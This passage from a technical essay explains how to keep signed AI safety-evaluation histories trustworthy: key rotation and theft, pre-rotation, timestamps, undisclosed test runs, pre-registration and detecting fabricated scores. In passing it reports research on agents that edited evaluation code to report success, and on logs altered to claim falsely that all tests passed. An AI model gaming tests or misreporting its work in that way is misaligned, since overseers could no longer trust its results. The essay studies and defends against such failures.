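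Key rotation is the planned replacement of a key that is still secure, so its existing signatures remain valid. Revocation usually follows a theft. The evaluator declares the key untrustworthy from a stated time, and readers then have to work out which of its signatures are genuine. Changing the signature algorithm affects far more people, because if an algorithm is broken, every key that uses it becomes insecure, including those of timestamping authorities and witnesses, even if none has been stolen.

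### Recording a rotation

The evaluator can announce a new key in the chain itself. Suppose it makes a planned change in record 70:

```
{
  "sequence": 70,
  "previous": "sha256:c19e...",
  "type":     "key rotation",
  "old_key":  "ed25519:77a1...",
  "new_key":  "ed25519:e40c...",
  "reason":   "planned yearly change"
}
```

Both keys sign this record. The old key's signature shows that whoever held the old key chose the new one. The new key's signature proves that the signer has the matching private key. Without that proof, a typing error in "new_key" would leave the evaluator unable to sign record 71. A dishonest evaluator could also enter another company's public key and pass off that company's signed reports as its own.

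The verifier then follows a simple rule:

1. Start with the evaluator's first public key, which must come from a trust anchor outside the chain.
2. Check each record's signature with the key authorised at that position.
3. At a rotation record, check both signatures, then use the new key from the next record onwards.

The old key therefore covers records 1 to 70 and the new key covers record 71 onwards. A hospital that checked everything with the evaluator's current key would wrongly reject the first 69 records. Accepting any key the evaluator had ever used would be worse, because someone who found a retired key on an old laptop could then sign record 90.

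shard_core's *keychain.rs*, part of a software library, shows how a working rotation system can fall short of this rule. Only the old key signs the rotation, so nothing proves possession of the new one. To decide whether a key was valid for a commit (a saved change to a project), the code compares the commit's stated time with dates in the key files. Those dates come from the signer's own clock, and the key files carry no signature. The code also saves each retired private key in an archive folder. Anyone who copied the folder could sign a commit today, date it to last year and pass this check, although other parts of the software might still catch the forgery.

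An evaluator should instead judge keys by position and destroy each private key when it retires it. Later verifiers need only the public key.

### A rival rotation

The rule works as long as nobody else has the old key. WebOfTrust's glossary entry *pre rotation* notes that someone who steals the current key can sign statements and even take full control of an identity by rotating to their own key.

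A retired key can be dangerous too. Suppose a thief finds a forgotten backup of the old key a month after record 70. The thief can't add record 90 to the real chain, because that position needs the new key, but can copy the first 69 records and sign a different record 70:

```
                 +--> 70: evaluator's new key --> 71 --> ...
1 --> ... --> 69-+
                 +--> 70: thief's key ---------> 71 --> ...
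```

Both branches pass every step of the verifier's rule. The thief could also start the branch earlier and replace the March result. The hospital can reject the thief's branch only if it has an anchored chain head from the evaluator's branch.

### Requiring several keys

One defence is to require more than one key to authorise a replacement. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for delivering software updates safely, does this with a file called the root metadata. The file lists the trusted keys and sets a threshold, the number of keys that must sign. A new version of the file needs signatures from a threshold of the old root keys and a threshold of the new ones.

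In the specification's example, version 1 has a threshold of two and version 2 has a threshold of three. Version 2 therefore needs signatures from at least two of the keys in version 1 and at least three of the keys in version 2. If two of the signing keys appear in both versions, three signatures can meet both requirements. The software counts each key only once towards a threshold, so a thief with one key can't meet either threshold by signing more than once.

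With a threshold of m out of n keys, a thief needs m keys to take control, and the owner can recover after losing up to n − m. RSTUF's *Signing Keys*, the documentation for a service based on TUF, gives the example of an organisation with five root keys and a threshold of two. A thief would need two keys, and the organisation could lose three and still recover. Raising the threshold to four would make theft harder, but losing two keys would then lock the organisation out.

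TUF also recommends keeping the root keys offline. An evaluator could do the same, signing its daily records with an ordinary key and using the root keys only to replace that key. Someone who broke into the evaluator's testing system could then sign false records but couldn't authorise a new key.

A computer that has been offline for a long time may have an old list of root keys. TUF requires it to download every later version in order and check each one against the version before it. A computer with version 3 can't skip to version 6, because the two might not share any keys. Each version number must be exactly one higher than the last, which prevents an attacker from sending the computer back to an older list.

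TUF is meant to identify the files that users should install now, so it checks them against the latest keys. In an evaluation history, the evaluator's old records still carry signatures made with old keys, so the hospital also has to keep each past list of keys and know which records that list covers.

Thresholds also don't guarantee that the hospital hears about a replacement. An attacker who controls the server can withhold the new root metadata without stealing any keys, which TUF calls a freeze attack. When the old metadata expires, the hospital knows it needs a newer version. According to Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files*, the files in the company's signing service expire after 52 weeks by default. With that setting, an attacker might keep a stolen key in use for almost a year. An evaluator's list of keys should therefore expire sooner, perhaps after a month.

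*Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, a proposed addition to TUF, would let the holders of some keys replace them without involving an offline key. They would publish a "rotate" file containing the new keys, signed with a threshold number of the old ones. This is more convenient, but a thief who stole enough of the old keys could also replace them.

### Committing to the next key in advance

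An evaluator can also choose its next key before anyone has a chance to steal the current one. Smith (2019), in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)*, calls this pre-rotation. The evaluator creates two key pairs at the start. It publishes the first public key in full but only a digest of the second:

| Record | Signing key, in full | Next key, as a digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key 1 | H(key 2) |
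| 70 | Key 2 | H(key 3) |
| 140 | Key 3 | H(key 4) |

At record 70, the evaluator reveals the public half of key 2 and signs with the private half. The verifier hashes the public key and compares the result with the digest in record 1. A thief with key 1 can't sign a rival record 70, because that would require a different key whose public half has the same digest. Record 70 doesn't need a signature from key 1, so the evaluator can recover even if it has lost that key.

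Pre-rotation protects control of the chain, but a thief with key 1 can still sign false test results until the evaluator notices the theft and moves to key 2. Trust Over IP's *KERI V1.1* (2026), a later specification of the system, proposes that witnesses require a separate proof of identity before they accept a record, so the thief would also have to defeat that check.

Theft of key 2 before record 70 would be much worse. The thief could rotate first and commit to a next key that only the thief holds. Verifiers accept the first version of a record that they see, so the evaluator's record 70 would look like the forgery. Witnesses can't prevent this, because a rotation can also replace the witnesses. Trust Over IP warns that the loss of control may be irreversible. Key 2 should therefore stay offline until the evaluator needs it, and the evaluator can split it into several keys and require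 a minimum number of them to sign.

As another safeguard, a second organisation can approve every rotation in its own chain. Trust Over IP calls this cooperative delegation. A thief would then need the keys of both organisations. For example, a government institute could approve the keys of its testing contractors.

Old keys remain a risk even with pre-rotation. Once key 2 has signed record 70, the evaluator uses it for ordinary records, which exposes it to theft. A thief who later gets key 2 can write a rival record 70 that commits to a different key 3. The evaluator can reduce this risk by using each rotation key only once and signing ordinary records with other keys. Otherwise, the hospital has to compare record 70 with a copy that someone saved before the theft, so an evaluator that uses KERI still needs anchoring.

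### Keys that evolve

The thief in these examples can backdate records because a private key works equally well for any date. Bellare and Miner (1999), in *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, describe keys that don't. The public key stays the same, but the signer updates the private key at regular intervals, such as every day:

sk_(t+1) = f(sk_t).

Here sk_t is the private key for period t, and f is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The signer erases sk_t after calculating the next key. Each signature includes its period number, which the verifier also checks. Someone who steals the private key for 10 May can't work backwards to the key for 3 March, so they can't sign anything for that period.

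This protects the evaluator from thieves, but a dishonest evaluator could still deceive the hospital by keeping its March key and using it in December to sign a new result dated March. Even an honest evaluator might have an old key in a forgotten backup.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies the idea to a hash chain that certifies how a developer trained a model. Each record contains its own data, the digest of the previous record and the public key for the next record. The corresponding private key signs one record and then expires, and the program derives the next private key from a hash of the expired one. The verifier must therefore use a different key for each record.

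Liu and Sharma assume that the developer may be dishonest, so they can't let it hold the keys. In their practical version, an obfuscated program creates the keys and signs the records. The security of this version depends on the developer being unable to copy or alter the program. A separate long-term key must also certify the first key in the chain, so someone must still protect that separate key for years.

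In KERI, the next key is independent of the current one, so stealing the current key doesn't let the thief choose its replacement. In Liu and Sharma's chain of evolving keys, a thief who steals one key can calculate all the later ones but none of the earlier ones. An evaluator could combine the two methods by signing with an evolving key and committing to an independent replacement stored offline.

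### Short-lived certificates

With Sigstore, evaluators don't need to store a signing key. The evaluator's software creates a new key pair and logs in to an identity provider, such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the public key to that account. The software signs the record, a public log or timestamping service records the time, and the software discards the private key.

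By December, the certificate will have expired long ago, so the hospital uses the time from the log or timestamping service to check that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

With no long-term key to steal, an attacker would target the evaluator's account, because anyone who controlled it could get a valid certificate and sign false records. The evaluator can search the public log for forgeries. But the hospital now has to trust the identity provider, the certificate authority and whoever records the time. These parties also need to replace their own keys, and Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the new ones.

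The table below compares what someone who steals a current signing key could do before the evaluator finds out.

| Defence | Sign new records | Authorise a new key | Backdate records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the old key signs the new one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate root keys with a threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Digest of the next key, published in advance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolving key | Yes | Yes | No |
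| Short-lived certificate | Only for minutes | No | No, if the recorded times are right |

Outside timestamps would expose backdated records in every row. None of these defences prevents a thief from signing new records straight after the theft.

### Stolen in May, discovered in June

Suppose a thief copies the evaluator's ordinary signing key on 10 May. The evaluator discovers the theft on 2 June, uses its offline root keys to authorise a new signing key, and revokes the old key with effect from 10 May. The hospital later receives three records, dated 3 March, 15 May and 20 June. All three have valid signatures from the old key.

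| Date in the record | Without an outside timestamp | With an outside timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Doubtful | Stands if the timestamp is earlier than 10 May |
| 15 May | Doubtful | Still doubtful |
| 20 June | Reject | Reject |

The date in a record doesn't prove when it was signed, because whoever signs the record also writes the date. The thief could have written the "3 March" record on 25 May. A timestamp from 6 March rules this out, since the thief didn't have the key then. An anchored chain head from before 10 May would also rule it out if it covers the record and its signature.

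The timestamp must cover the signature as well as the contents. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could write a false report in March, have it timestamped and buy the stolen key in May to sign it. The timestamp would be genuine, but it would prove only that the text existed in March.

A timestamp can't show whether the 15 May record is genuine, because both the evaluator and the thief could sign on that day. The evaluator can compare the record with its own files and transcripts. If the record is genuine, the evaluator can add a new record, signed with the new key, that contains the old record's digest and confirms the result. The hospital would then rely on a statement from June, supported by whatever evidence the evaluator still has.

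The 20 June record fails because the evaluator had already revoked the old key. If the evaluator had signed it with the new key, it would be valid even without a timestamp, although readers would still have to trust the evaluator for the exact date.

If the evaluator had used an evolving key that changed every day and had erased its March keys, the 3 March record would remain valid without a timestamp, but the 15 May record would still be doubtful.

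The date of the theft may be uncertain. If investigators can show only that the thief broke in between 20 April and 2 June, the evaluator should revoke the key from 20 April. It can also give the number and digest of the last record it is sure about, so readers know exactly where the doubtful records begin.

A dishonest evaluator could disown an embarrassing result by falsely claiming that its key was stolen. It might say in June that someone had stolen the key on 1 March, which would cast doubt on the 3 March record even with a timestamp from 6 March. The hospital can't disprove this from the signatures. But the claim would also cast doubt on every other record the key had signed since 1 March, and an auditor could ask for evidence of the theft.

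### Renewing old timestamps

The timestamp from 6 March is itself a signature, so it also becomes unreliable with age. RFC 4998, a standard by Gondrom and colleagues, solves this by adding a new timestamp before that happens.

Suppose an authority timestamps record 41 in 2026, using a signature algorithm that cryptographers expect to fail in about 2035. In 2033, the evaluator gets a second timestamp, made with a stronger algorithm, that covers the first. An auditor in 2045 can use the second timestamp to confirm that the first existed in 2033, when nobody could forge it, so the 2026 date is still good evidence. If the evaluator had waited until 2036, the second timestamp would prove only that the first existed at a time when someone could have forged it, and no later renewal could fix that.

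This method, called timestamp renewal, takes little work because the evaluator needs only the old timestamp, not the record. The evaluator can also combine many old timestamps in a Merkle tree and renew them together. The evaluator has to renew earlier if the authority's certificate expires before its algorithm fails.

If the hash function is weakening, the evaluator needs the more laborious hash-tree renewal. A forger might soon be able to create a different record with the same digest, and the old timestamp would fit both. The evaluator therefore has to hash the original data again with a new function. If d is the record and T is the full set of its earlier timestamps, the evaluator gets a new timestamp for

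h′ = H_new(H_new(d) ‖ H_new(T)).

Each record in an evaluation history also contains digests of other files, so rehashing the records isn't enough. Record 41, for example, identifies its transcripts by a SHA-256 digest. If SHA-256 became weak enough, someone could create false transcripts that matched that digest. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to hash the real transcripts with the new function while SHA-256 was still reliable, then enter the new digests in the chain. The developer would have to do the same for its model files. Nobody can renew the digest of a file that the evaluator has deleted.

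The auditor also needs to know which algorithms were safe at each date. RFC 4998 lets the evaluator store this information with the timestamps, along with certificates and lists of revoked keys. The standard's examples treat 768-bit RSA keys as valid until 1998, 1,024-bit RSA keys until 2008 and SHA-1 until 2010.

Researchers sometimes discover that an algorithm was already weak when people were relying on it. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least two sets of timestamps that use different hash functions and come from authorities with different signature algorithms. Existing software can handle much of this work. For example, the Bouncy Castle cryptography library's documentation page *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* lists functions that request both kinds of renewal.

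Results from trusted hardware have the same problem. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal to run safety benchmarks inside trusted execution environments, acknowledges that it depends on the hardware providers. An evaluator that relies on hardware attestation should therefore archive the providers' public keys, certificates and revocation notices with its records.

### Preparing for quantum computers

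A large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key in most of the signature schemes now in common use, including RSA and Ed25519. Anyone with such a machine could sign as the evaluator without stealing the private key. Hash functions such as SHA-256 would be much less vulnerable. In August 2024, NIST published its first standards for post-quantum signatures, which are meant to resist these attacks.

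The evaluator can move to a post-quantum key with an ordinary rotation record, but it has to do so before quantum computers can break the old key. After that, anyone with such a computer could sign a rival rotation. The evaluator should also anchor the rotation record and all earlier records in a way that doesn't depend on the old algorithms, because a quantum computer could forge their signatures too. A post-quantum timestamp would work, and so would a digest printed in a newspaper, which relies only on a hash function.

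During the changeover, the evaluator can sign each record with both an old key and a post-quantum key. Older software can still check the signature it supports. A hospital that requires both signatures is safe unless both algorithms fail. This is useful because cryptographers have had less time to attack the post-quantum algorithms.

KERI offers some protection against a surprise quantum attack. The attacker can see the current public key and calculate its private key, but can see only a digest of the next public key. In the recovery procedure that Trust Over IP describes, the evaluator reveals the next public key, uses its private key once to approve the rotation, and gives it no authority to sign ordinary records. The same rotation installs post-quantum keys for future use. Once the evaluator reveals the next public key, the attacker could start calculating its private key, so witnesses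 have to receive the rotation before the attacker finishes.

### When an evaluator closes or changes hands

An evaluator may shut down while its signing keys still work. If it closes in an orderly way, it should add a final record that closes the chain, anchor the last chain head with several outside parties, and destroy its private keys. Otherwise, someone who bought its old computers could sign new results in its name. The records, transcripts and public keys should go to an archive that agrees to keep renewing the timestamps. If the evaluator used short-lived certificates, someone also has to keep control of its accounts and web domain, because a new owner of the domain might be able to get certificates in the evaluator's name.

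After the closure, nobody can sign a superseding record as the original evaluator. If a researcher found a grading error two years later, the hospital's software would reject a correction from anyone else. The final record should name a successor, such as the archive or another evaluator, with authority to issue corrections.

Reserve keys can help if the closure is sudden. Trust Over IP gives an example with three keys weighted 1/2 each and two reserve keys weighted 1/4 each, where a rotation needs a total weight of at least 1. Three of the evaluator's directors could hold the main keys, and two outside custodians could hold the reserve keys. Any two directors could then replace the signing key, and so could one director with both custodians. The custodians together have a weight of only 1/2, so they can't take over by themselves, but they also can't replace the key if all three directors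 are gone. Four custodians with a weight of 1/4 each could replace it without a director if all four agreed.

Suppose the developer of version 3 buys Example Evaluations Ltd. If the company keeps the same key, its signatures will look the same as before, but they will no longer come from an independent evaluator. The company should rotate its key on the day of the sale and state the change of ownership in the rotation record. It should also destroy the old private key before the developer can get it and use it to sign a different record of its own past results.

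Readers also need to link a key to a legal entity. LF Decentralized Trust reports that GLEIF, a foundation that oversees identification codes for companies, chose KERI for a "verifiable" version of those codes. Such a code could help an auditor work out which company held a key, but the auditor would still have to find out who owned the company at the time.

Some evaluators work under contract for a larger organisation, such as a government institute. The institute can hold the rotation keys while the contractor holds the signing keys, an arrangement Trust Over IP calls custodial rotation. If the contractor closes, or a developer buys it, the institute can authorise a new contractor's keys in the same chain without the old contractor's cooperation.

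## Evaluations that never enter the record

Hash chains, witnesses and careful key management protect only records that exist. They can't help if version 3 fails a safety test and nobody records the failure. Leaving a failure unrecorded is safer for a dishonest developer than deleting records from the end of a chain, because no outsider can have the digest of a record that never existed.

### Two histories, one chain

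Suppose the developer tests its own model, keeps its own chain and claims that version 3 has never failed the Harmful Requests test. The argument that the chain cannot confirm this claim has four premises:

1. The developer alone decides which test runs become records.
2. A run that doesn't become a record leaves no trace in anything the hospital can see.
3. A check of the chain uses only the records, signatures and digests that the developer supplies.
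4. The same check on the same data always gives the same answer.

In one possible history, the developer runs the test on Tuesday and version 3 passes. In another, version 3 fails on Monday and passes when the developer reruns the test on Tuesday, and the developer records only Tuesday's run. By the first two premises, the hospital can receive the same chain in both cases. By the other two, any check gives the same answer for both. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, so a check that never makes mistakes can't confirm it in either case.

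*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves a general version of this. It assumes, in the audited party's favor, that the party may leave actions out but never records one that didn't happen. An auditor's rule can return "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", and it is sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones. A sound rule has to return "undecidable" for the two histories above. A corollary extends this result to signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders. Anchoring the chain every Friday therefore doesn't help, because the missing run changes neither the records nor the anchored digest.

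The proof takes only a few lines and is mainly useful for showing what a remedy must do. Either someone other than the developer must decide what enters the record, or each run must leave evidence outside the developer's control.

### The experiment with 28 false logs

The paper supports its corollary with the experiment on agent logs described earlier. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it on aider, a program that lets a language model edit code. They added a hash chain to aider's log and altered the way aider saved the model's replies. In 14 runs, aider left the model's first reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had not written, claiming that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it hashes whatever aider writes.

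A separate program recorded every message between aider and the model, along with the processes that ran and the files that changed. The researchers exposed all 28 by comparing this record with aider's own log. They treated a reply missing from aider's log as an omission and text that appeared only in aider's log as a fabrication.

Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the rules for the comparison before making 84 new runs with a different model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented text raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. Reading the log alone worked much less well. The researchers asked two language models whether aider's logs were faithful, and neither could tell faithful logs from those with a missing reply. One model rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing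 reply and 5 of 13 faithful logs. The other rejected 8 of 14 and 11 of 14.

Omissions can also happen by accident. SWE-agent, another coding program, lost some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs without any interference. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Evaluation software could lose crashed runs in the same way, so a gap in the record doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest.

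These were logs of short coding tasks, none longer than seven minutes, while an evaluation history covers months of tests. The argument still applies, because it holds whenever a party chooses what to record about its own conduct. The remedy is harder to transfer. Aider has to contact its model, so a log kept at that point captures every message, but a developer with its own weights can run a test on its own computers without contacting anyone.

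### Twenty attempts at a test

Suppose version 3 has a 50% chance of passing each run of a test. The developer runs the test 20 times and records only the best result. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.5^20 = 1 − 1/1,048,576, or about 99.9999%.

Even a model that passed only 5% of its runs would have a 64% chance of passing at least once.

The signed pass is almost worthless as evidence. If the hospital knew that the developer had run the test only once, a pass would favour a 95% pass rate over a 50% pass rate by 95 to 50. After 20 hidden attempts, a model with either pass rate is nearly certain to have passed at least once.

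Selection can also improve a score. Suppose the model's true rate of harmful answers is 3%. In a run of 1,000 prompts it would give 30 harmful answers on average. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 5.4.

The lowest of 20 such results is, on average, about 20 harmful answers, or about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. The invented March record reports 20. Every field in that record could be accurate and every transcript genuine, and the hospital would still get a figure a third below the true one. The hospital wouldn't see the problem from the record's confidence interval, because the evaluator calculated it as if there had been only one run.

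### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published a score for only the one they chose. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested between January and March 2025.

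To find out how much luck was involved, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

It is less clear how much a company could gain from 27 attempts. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also says that any company may test several versions, and that the scores of the identical copies are within each other's margins of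 error.

The overlapping margins don't refute the complaint, since a company that publishes only its higher score benefits from this kind of random variation. LMArena's better argument is that the leaderboard keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so the effect of early luck shrinks. It also planned to label some scores "provisional" until they had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. A safety test that the developer runs once and signs has no such correction, so the March record will still show 2% in December.

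Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores, so they cannot show what Meta gained. Some of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. But nobody disputes that companies could test privately, and LMArena confirms that it publishes results only for publicly available models. LMArena, an outside party, therefore had the missing results all along. A log kept by an outside party gives the hospital a complete history only if that party lets the hospital see it.

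### Making a missing test visible

Pre-registration, with the test and its pass mark timestamped in advance, doesn't by itself prevent selection, because the developer could register 20 runs and mention only one. It also needs a rule that the developer must close every registration by a deadline, with a result or an explained cancellation. A public register might then look like this:

```
R-118   registered 2 March   closed 12 March   passed: 2.0%
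R-119   registered 2 March   closed 12 March   failed: 3.4%
R-120   registered 9 March   due 23 March      still open
```

If R-120 is still open in April, the hospital can treat it as a failure until the developer explains.

The developer could still rehearse in private and register a run only when it expected to pass. But where results vary by chance, a model that passes half its runs still has only a 50% chance of passing the registered run, however many rehearsals came before. If a seed (the starting number for a random number generator) determines all of a test's random choices, however, the developer could try 20 seeds privately and register one that passed. An outsider should therefore choose the seed after the run is registered.

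An independent registrar can issue the sequence numbers instead of the evaluator. The hospital can then ask the registrar for the latest number and notice that the developer has shown it only R-118. This works only if nobody can start the test without a number.

The benchmark's owner can enforce that by keeping the questions secret and releasing them for one numbered run at a time. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score, with no option to withdraw one, and set a public limit on private tests, such as three versions per company at a time. Publishing every score is more important, because even with only three attempts in total, a model that passes half its runs has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once.

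Metering works best for the first run, because a developer could save the questions and train its model on them before the next one. Singh and colleagues note that a company that connects its model to Chatbot Arena through its own API receives every prompt sent to that model. The benchmark's owner therefore needs new questions for later runs.

An outside evaluator can also log its own work. Its software should sign a record at the start of each run, before the model answers anything, so that an abandoned run leaves an unfinished entry. The evaluator might omit runs too, but the developer's server keeps its own log of requests. If the signed history shows one run of 1,000 prompts but the server logged 3,000 requests, two runs may be missing. Dai and colleagues similarly compared their outside log of 708 model calls with the model provider's copies, and the two matched byte for byte.

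None of these measures covers a test that the developer designs and runs on its own computers. The hospital can refuse to rely on passing results from such tests, but it has no way to find the failures.

### PRML

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an open format for recording a pass mark before a test. Its author has funded the project personally since April 2026. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes a short text file, the manifest. An example on DEV Community has nine entries: the format's version, an identifier, the time, the metric, the comparison (such as "at least"), the pass mark, the dataset and its digest, the seed, and the producer's name.
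2. A program called falsify converts the manifest to a single agreed form and hashes it. In the example on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, the pass mark is an accuracy of 0.85.
3. The developer can send the manifest to a public registry, which gets a trusted timestamp and adds an entry to the Rekor log. A developer that wants secrecy can publish only the digest and timestamps.
4. The developer runs the test with its own software.
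5. The developer enters the observed accuracy, 0.934 in the example, and falsify returns PASS. It returns FAIL for a result below 0.85. If somebody has changed the pass mark to 0.80 since step 2, the digests no longer match and it returns TAMPERED.

The author's funding request on Manifund states that PRML doesn't prove a result correct but "proves the bar was locked first." That claim is slightly too strong because, according to PyPI, the timestamp doesn't show that the test came later. A developer could run the test on Monday, choose a pass mark that the result had already met, and register that mark on Tuesday. To rule this out, the hospital needs separate evidence of when the run began, such as an outside evaluator's log. The funding request describes the link between the manifest and the run as the main technical gap and seeks $13,000 to close it.

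The required entries also don't identify the model. A developer could register one pass mark, test 20 versions against it and report the best. The program can attach a model's digest when it exports the result, but by then the developer has already chosen the version. An evaluator that uses PRML should therefore put the model's digest in a second document and timestamp it before the run too.

PRML doesn't require users to close a registration. In *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, Öztürk says that users don't have to publish every claim they register, and treats selective publication as a matter of conduct outside the format's scope. The hospital could require closure in its contract. PyPI describes an evaluation in which the evaluators registered six pass marks for SynthID-Text, a watermark for machine-written text, in October 2026. They then published all 12 outcomes,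 including four that missed their pass marks, although PRML didn't require it.

The format is also largely untested by outsiders. One person wrote the specification and all four versions of the software. In Manifund's *independent cryptographic review of prml*, the author asks for money to hire someone to try to break them, and says the bigger problem may be that nobody else uses PRML.

### How rare is pre-registration?

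PRML's author read 29 published case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. Only three gave enough information for a reader to work out the rule for passing. The author sells services based on PRML, so this is not a neutral count, but the classification of each case study is public and others can dispute it.

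The author also cites *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a project that combines public information about AI evaluations in one format. The format has a field for a link to a pre-registration, which was filled in 0.0% of cases across 635 benchmarks.

The figure of zero is accurate, but it shows only that the sources for Evaluation Cards supplied no links, not that nobody pre-registers AI evaluations. The project takes nearly all its information from existing databases, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave commitments made before a test to separate pre-registration systems. A second field specific to the new format, on whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, was also empty for every benchmark. Pre-registration may well be rare, but a survey of evaluators would be better evidence.

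### When an assessment plan is enough

An assurance firm told PRML's author that the firm's managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing begins. The author calls this the best objection so far and accepts that the need for a separate format may be narrower than it first seemed. Fixing criteria in advance is also well established. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* advises auditors to agree on the decision rule before they examine any records, and bases this advice on the professional standard for assurance work.

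The objection holds if an independent firm writes the plan, keeps every dated version, runs the test itself and shows the plan to the people who rely on the result. A hospital that trusts the firm to report the score can reasonably trust it to report when it set the pass mark, so a public timestamp would add little.

This argument doesn't hold if the developer manages its own plan, because the developer could revise the pass mark after seeing the result. It is also weak if the developer pays the firm and the hospital can't see the plan, or if a dispute arises years later, after the firm has closed. In those cases, the firm could timestamp a digest of the plan at almost no cost, with or without PRML.

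The plan also governs only the tests the firm runs. If the developer had access to the same questions, it could have run the test 19 times before signing the contract.

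## False results with valid signatures

Suppose Example Evaluations Ltd never tests version 3. In March, an employee enters a result of 20 harmful answers out of 1,000 in record 41, fills the transcript field with the hash of a file of random characters, and signs the record. The signature is valid, the record links correctly to record 40, and the witnesses countersign the new chain head. A record of a real test would pass the same checks, so the hospital needs evidence about the test itself, which could come from four places.

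| Evidence | What it shows | Whom the hospital must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | Whether a second test gives a similar score | Whoever repeats it | About the same as the first test |
| Reading the transcripts | Whether the score fits the recorded answers | Whoever supplied the transcripts and whoever reads them | Usually less than another test |
| Running the test in a TEE | That particular code produced the score from particular files | The chip's maker and whoever inspected the code | A few percent more computing on well-configured GPUs |
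| Zero-knowledge proof | That a model with a particular digest gave particular answers | Whoever checked the proof software and the scoring | Many times the cost of running the model |

### Repeating the test

A second evaluator can easily catch a large lie. Suppose version 3 gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts, and the evaluator invented the 2%. A repeat with 1,000 prompts would find about 50 harmful answers. Two honest tests of that size, on a model with a true rate of 2%, would differ by 12 or fewer harmful answers about 95% of the time, if the answers are independent. The hospital could therefore be suspicious if a repeat finds more than 32, which would happen more than 99% of the time at a true rate of 5%.

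Small lies are much harder to detect. If the true rate is 2.9%, the repeat finds 29 harmful answers on average and more than 32 only about a quarter of the time. A much larger repeat would give the hospital the correct figure, but it still wouldn't prove that anyone lied, because at that rate an honest test of 1,000 prompts would find 20 or fewer about 5% of the time.

The second evaluator also needs the same model. If the developer has replaced the snapshot by December, a different score doesn't show that the March score was false. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that exact repetition requires the weights, the full context (including any hidden prompt) and the random seed. Customers of a closed model have none of these, so the hospital would have to rely on someone the developer gives access to.

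### Reading the transcripts

An auditor with the transcripts can regrade them without running the model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, but the record reports only 20. Then 30 of the 980 answers marked harmless have the wrong grade. An auditor who regrades 100 of the 980, chosen at random, has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the errors. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a dishonest evaluator would pick 100 correctly graded answers.

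Transcripts also show how a model reached its answers. Kirgis and colleagues list cybersecurity agents that found solutions to their challenges in online blogs, and agents that changed the evaluation code to make it report success. A passing result alone would have hidden both. They argue that analyzing transcripts costs far less than running more evaluations.

The digest in the record shows only that nobody has changed the transcripts since the evaluator signed. A dishonest evaluator could ask another model to write 1,000 refusals and hash those. This takes more effort than making up a score, and the evaluator has to do it before signing, without knowing what an auditor will ask. The forged transcripts also have to agree with other evidence, such as the developer's log of requests. A developer who is helping the evaluator can forge that log too.

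### Attestable Audits, step by step

A trusted execution environment makes it harder to invent a score, because a chip, not an employee, signs the result. *Attestable Audits* describes how this could work when the developer won't reveal its weights and the evaluator won't reveal its questions.

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. The TEE starts from a published software image and generates a new encryption key pair. The chip signs a hardware attestation containing the public key and digests of the software it loaded.
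3. The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation with the chip maker's public key and compare the digests with those of an image they trust. The developer then encrypts the model so that only this TEE can read it, and the evaluator does the same with the code and questions.
4. The TEE decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the system.
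5. The chip signs the result together with the digests of the model, the code and the questions. The TEE publishes this attestation in a transparency log.

If the full model is too large for the TEE, the developer can have a TEE quantize it before the test and sign the digests of both versions. This shows where the smaller copy came from, but not that the two models behave alike, so the hospital still has to decide whether a test of one is good evidence about the other.

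The paper also extends the method to the service that customers use. The service runs in a TEE that starts the model only if its digest matches the audited model's. Each response comes with an attestation linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. This would supply the link between tested and served models that Abraham and Bucknall couldn't find at any provider.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights reduced to 4 bits, in AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. The researchers sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with an ordinary CPU run and with the same model at 16 bits on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

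| | Enclave | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
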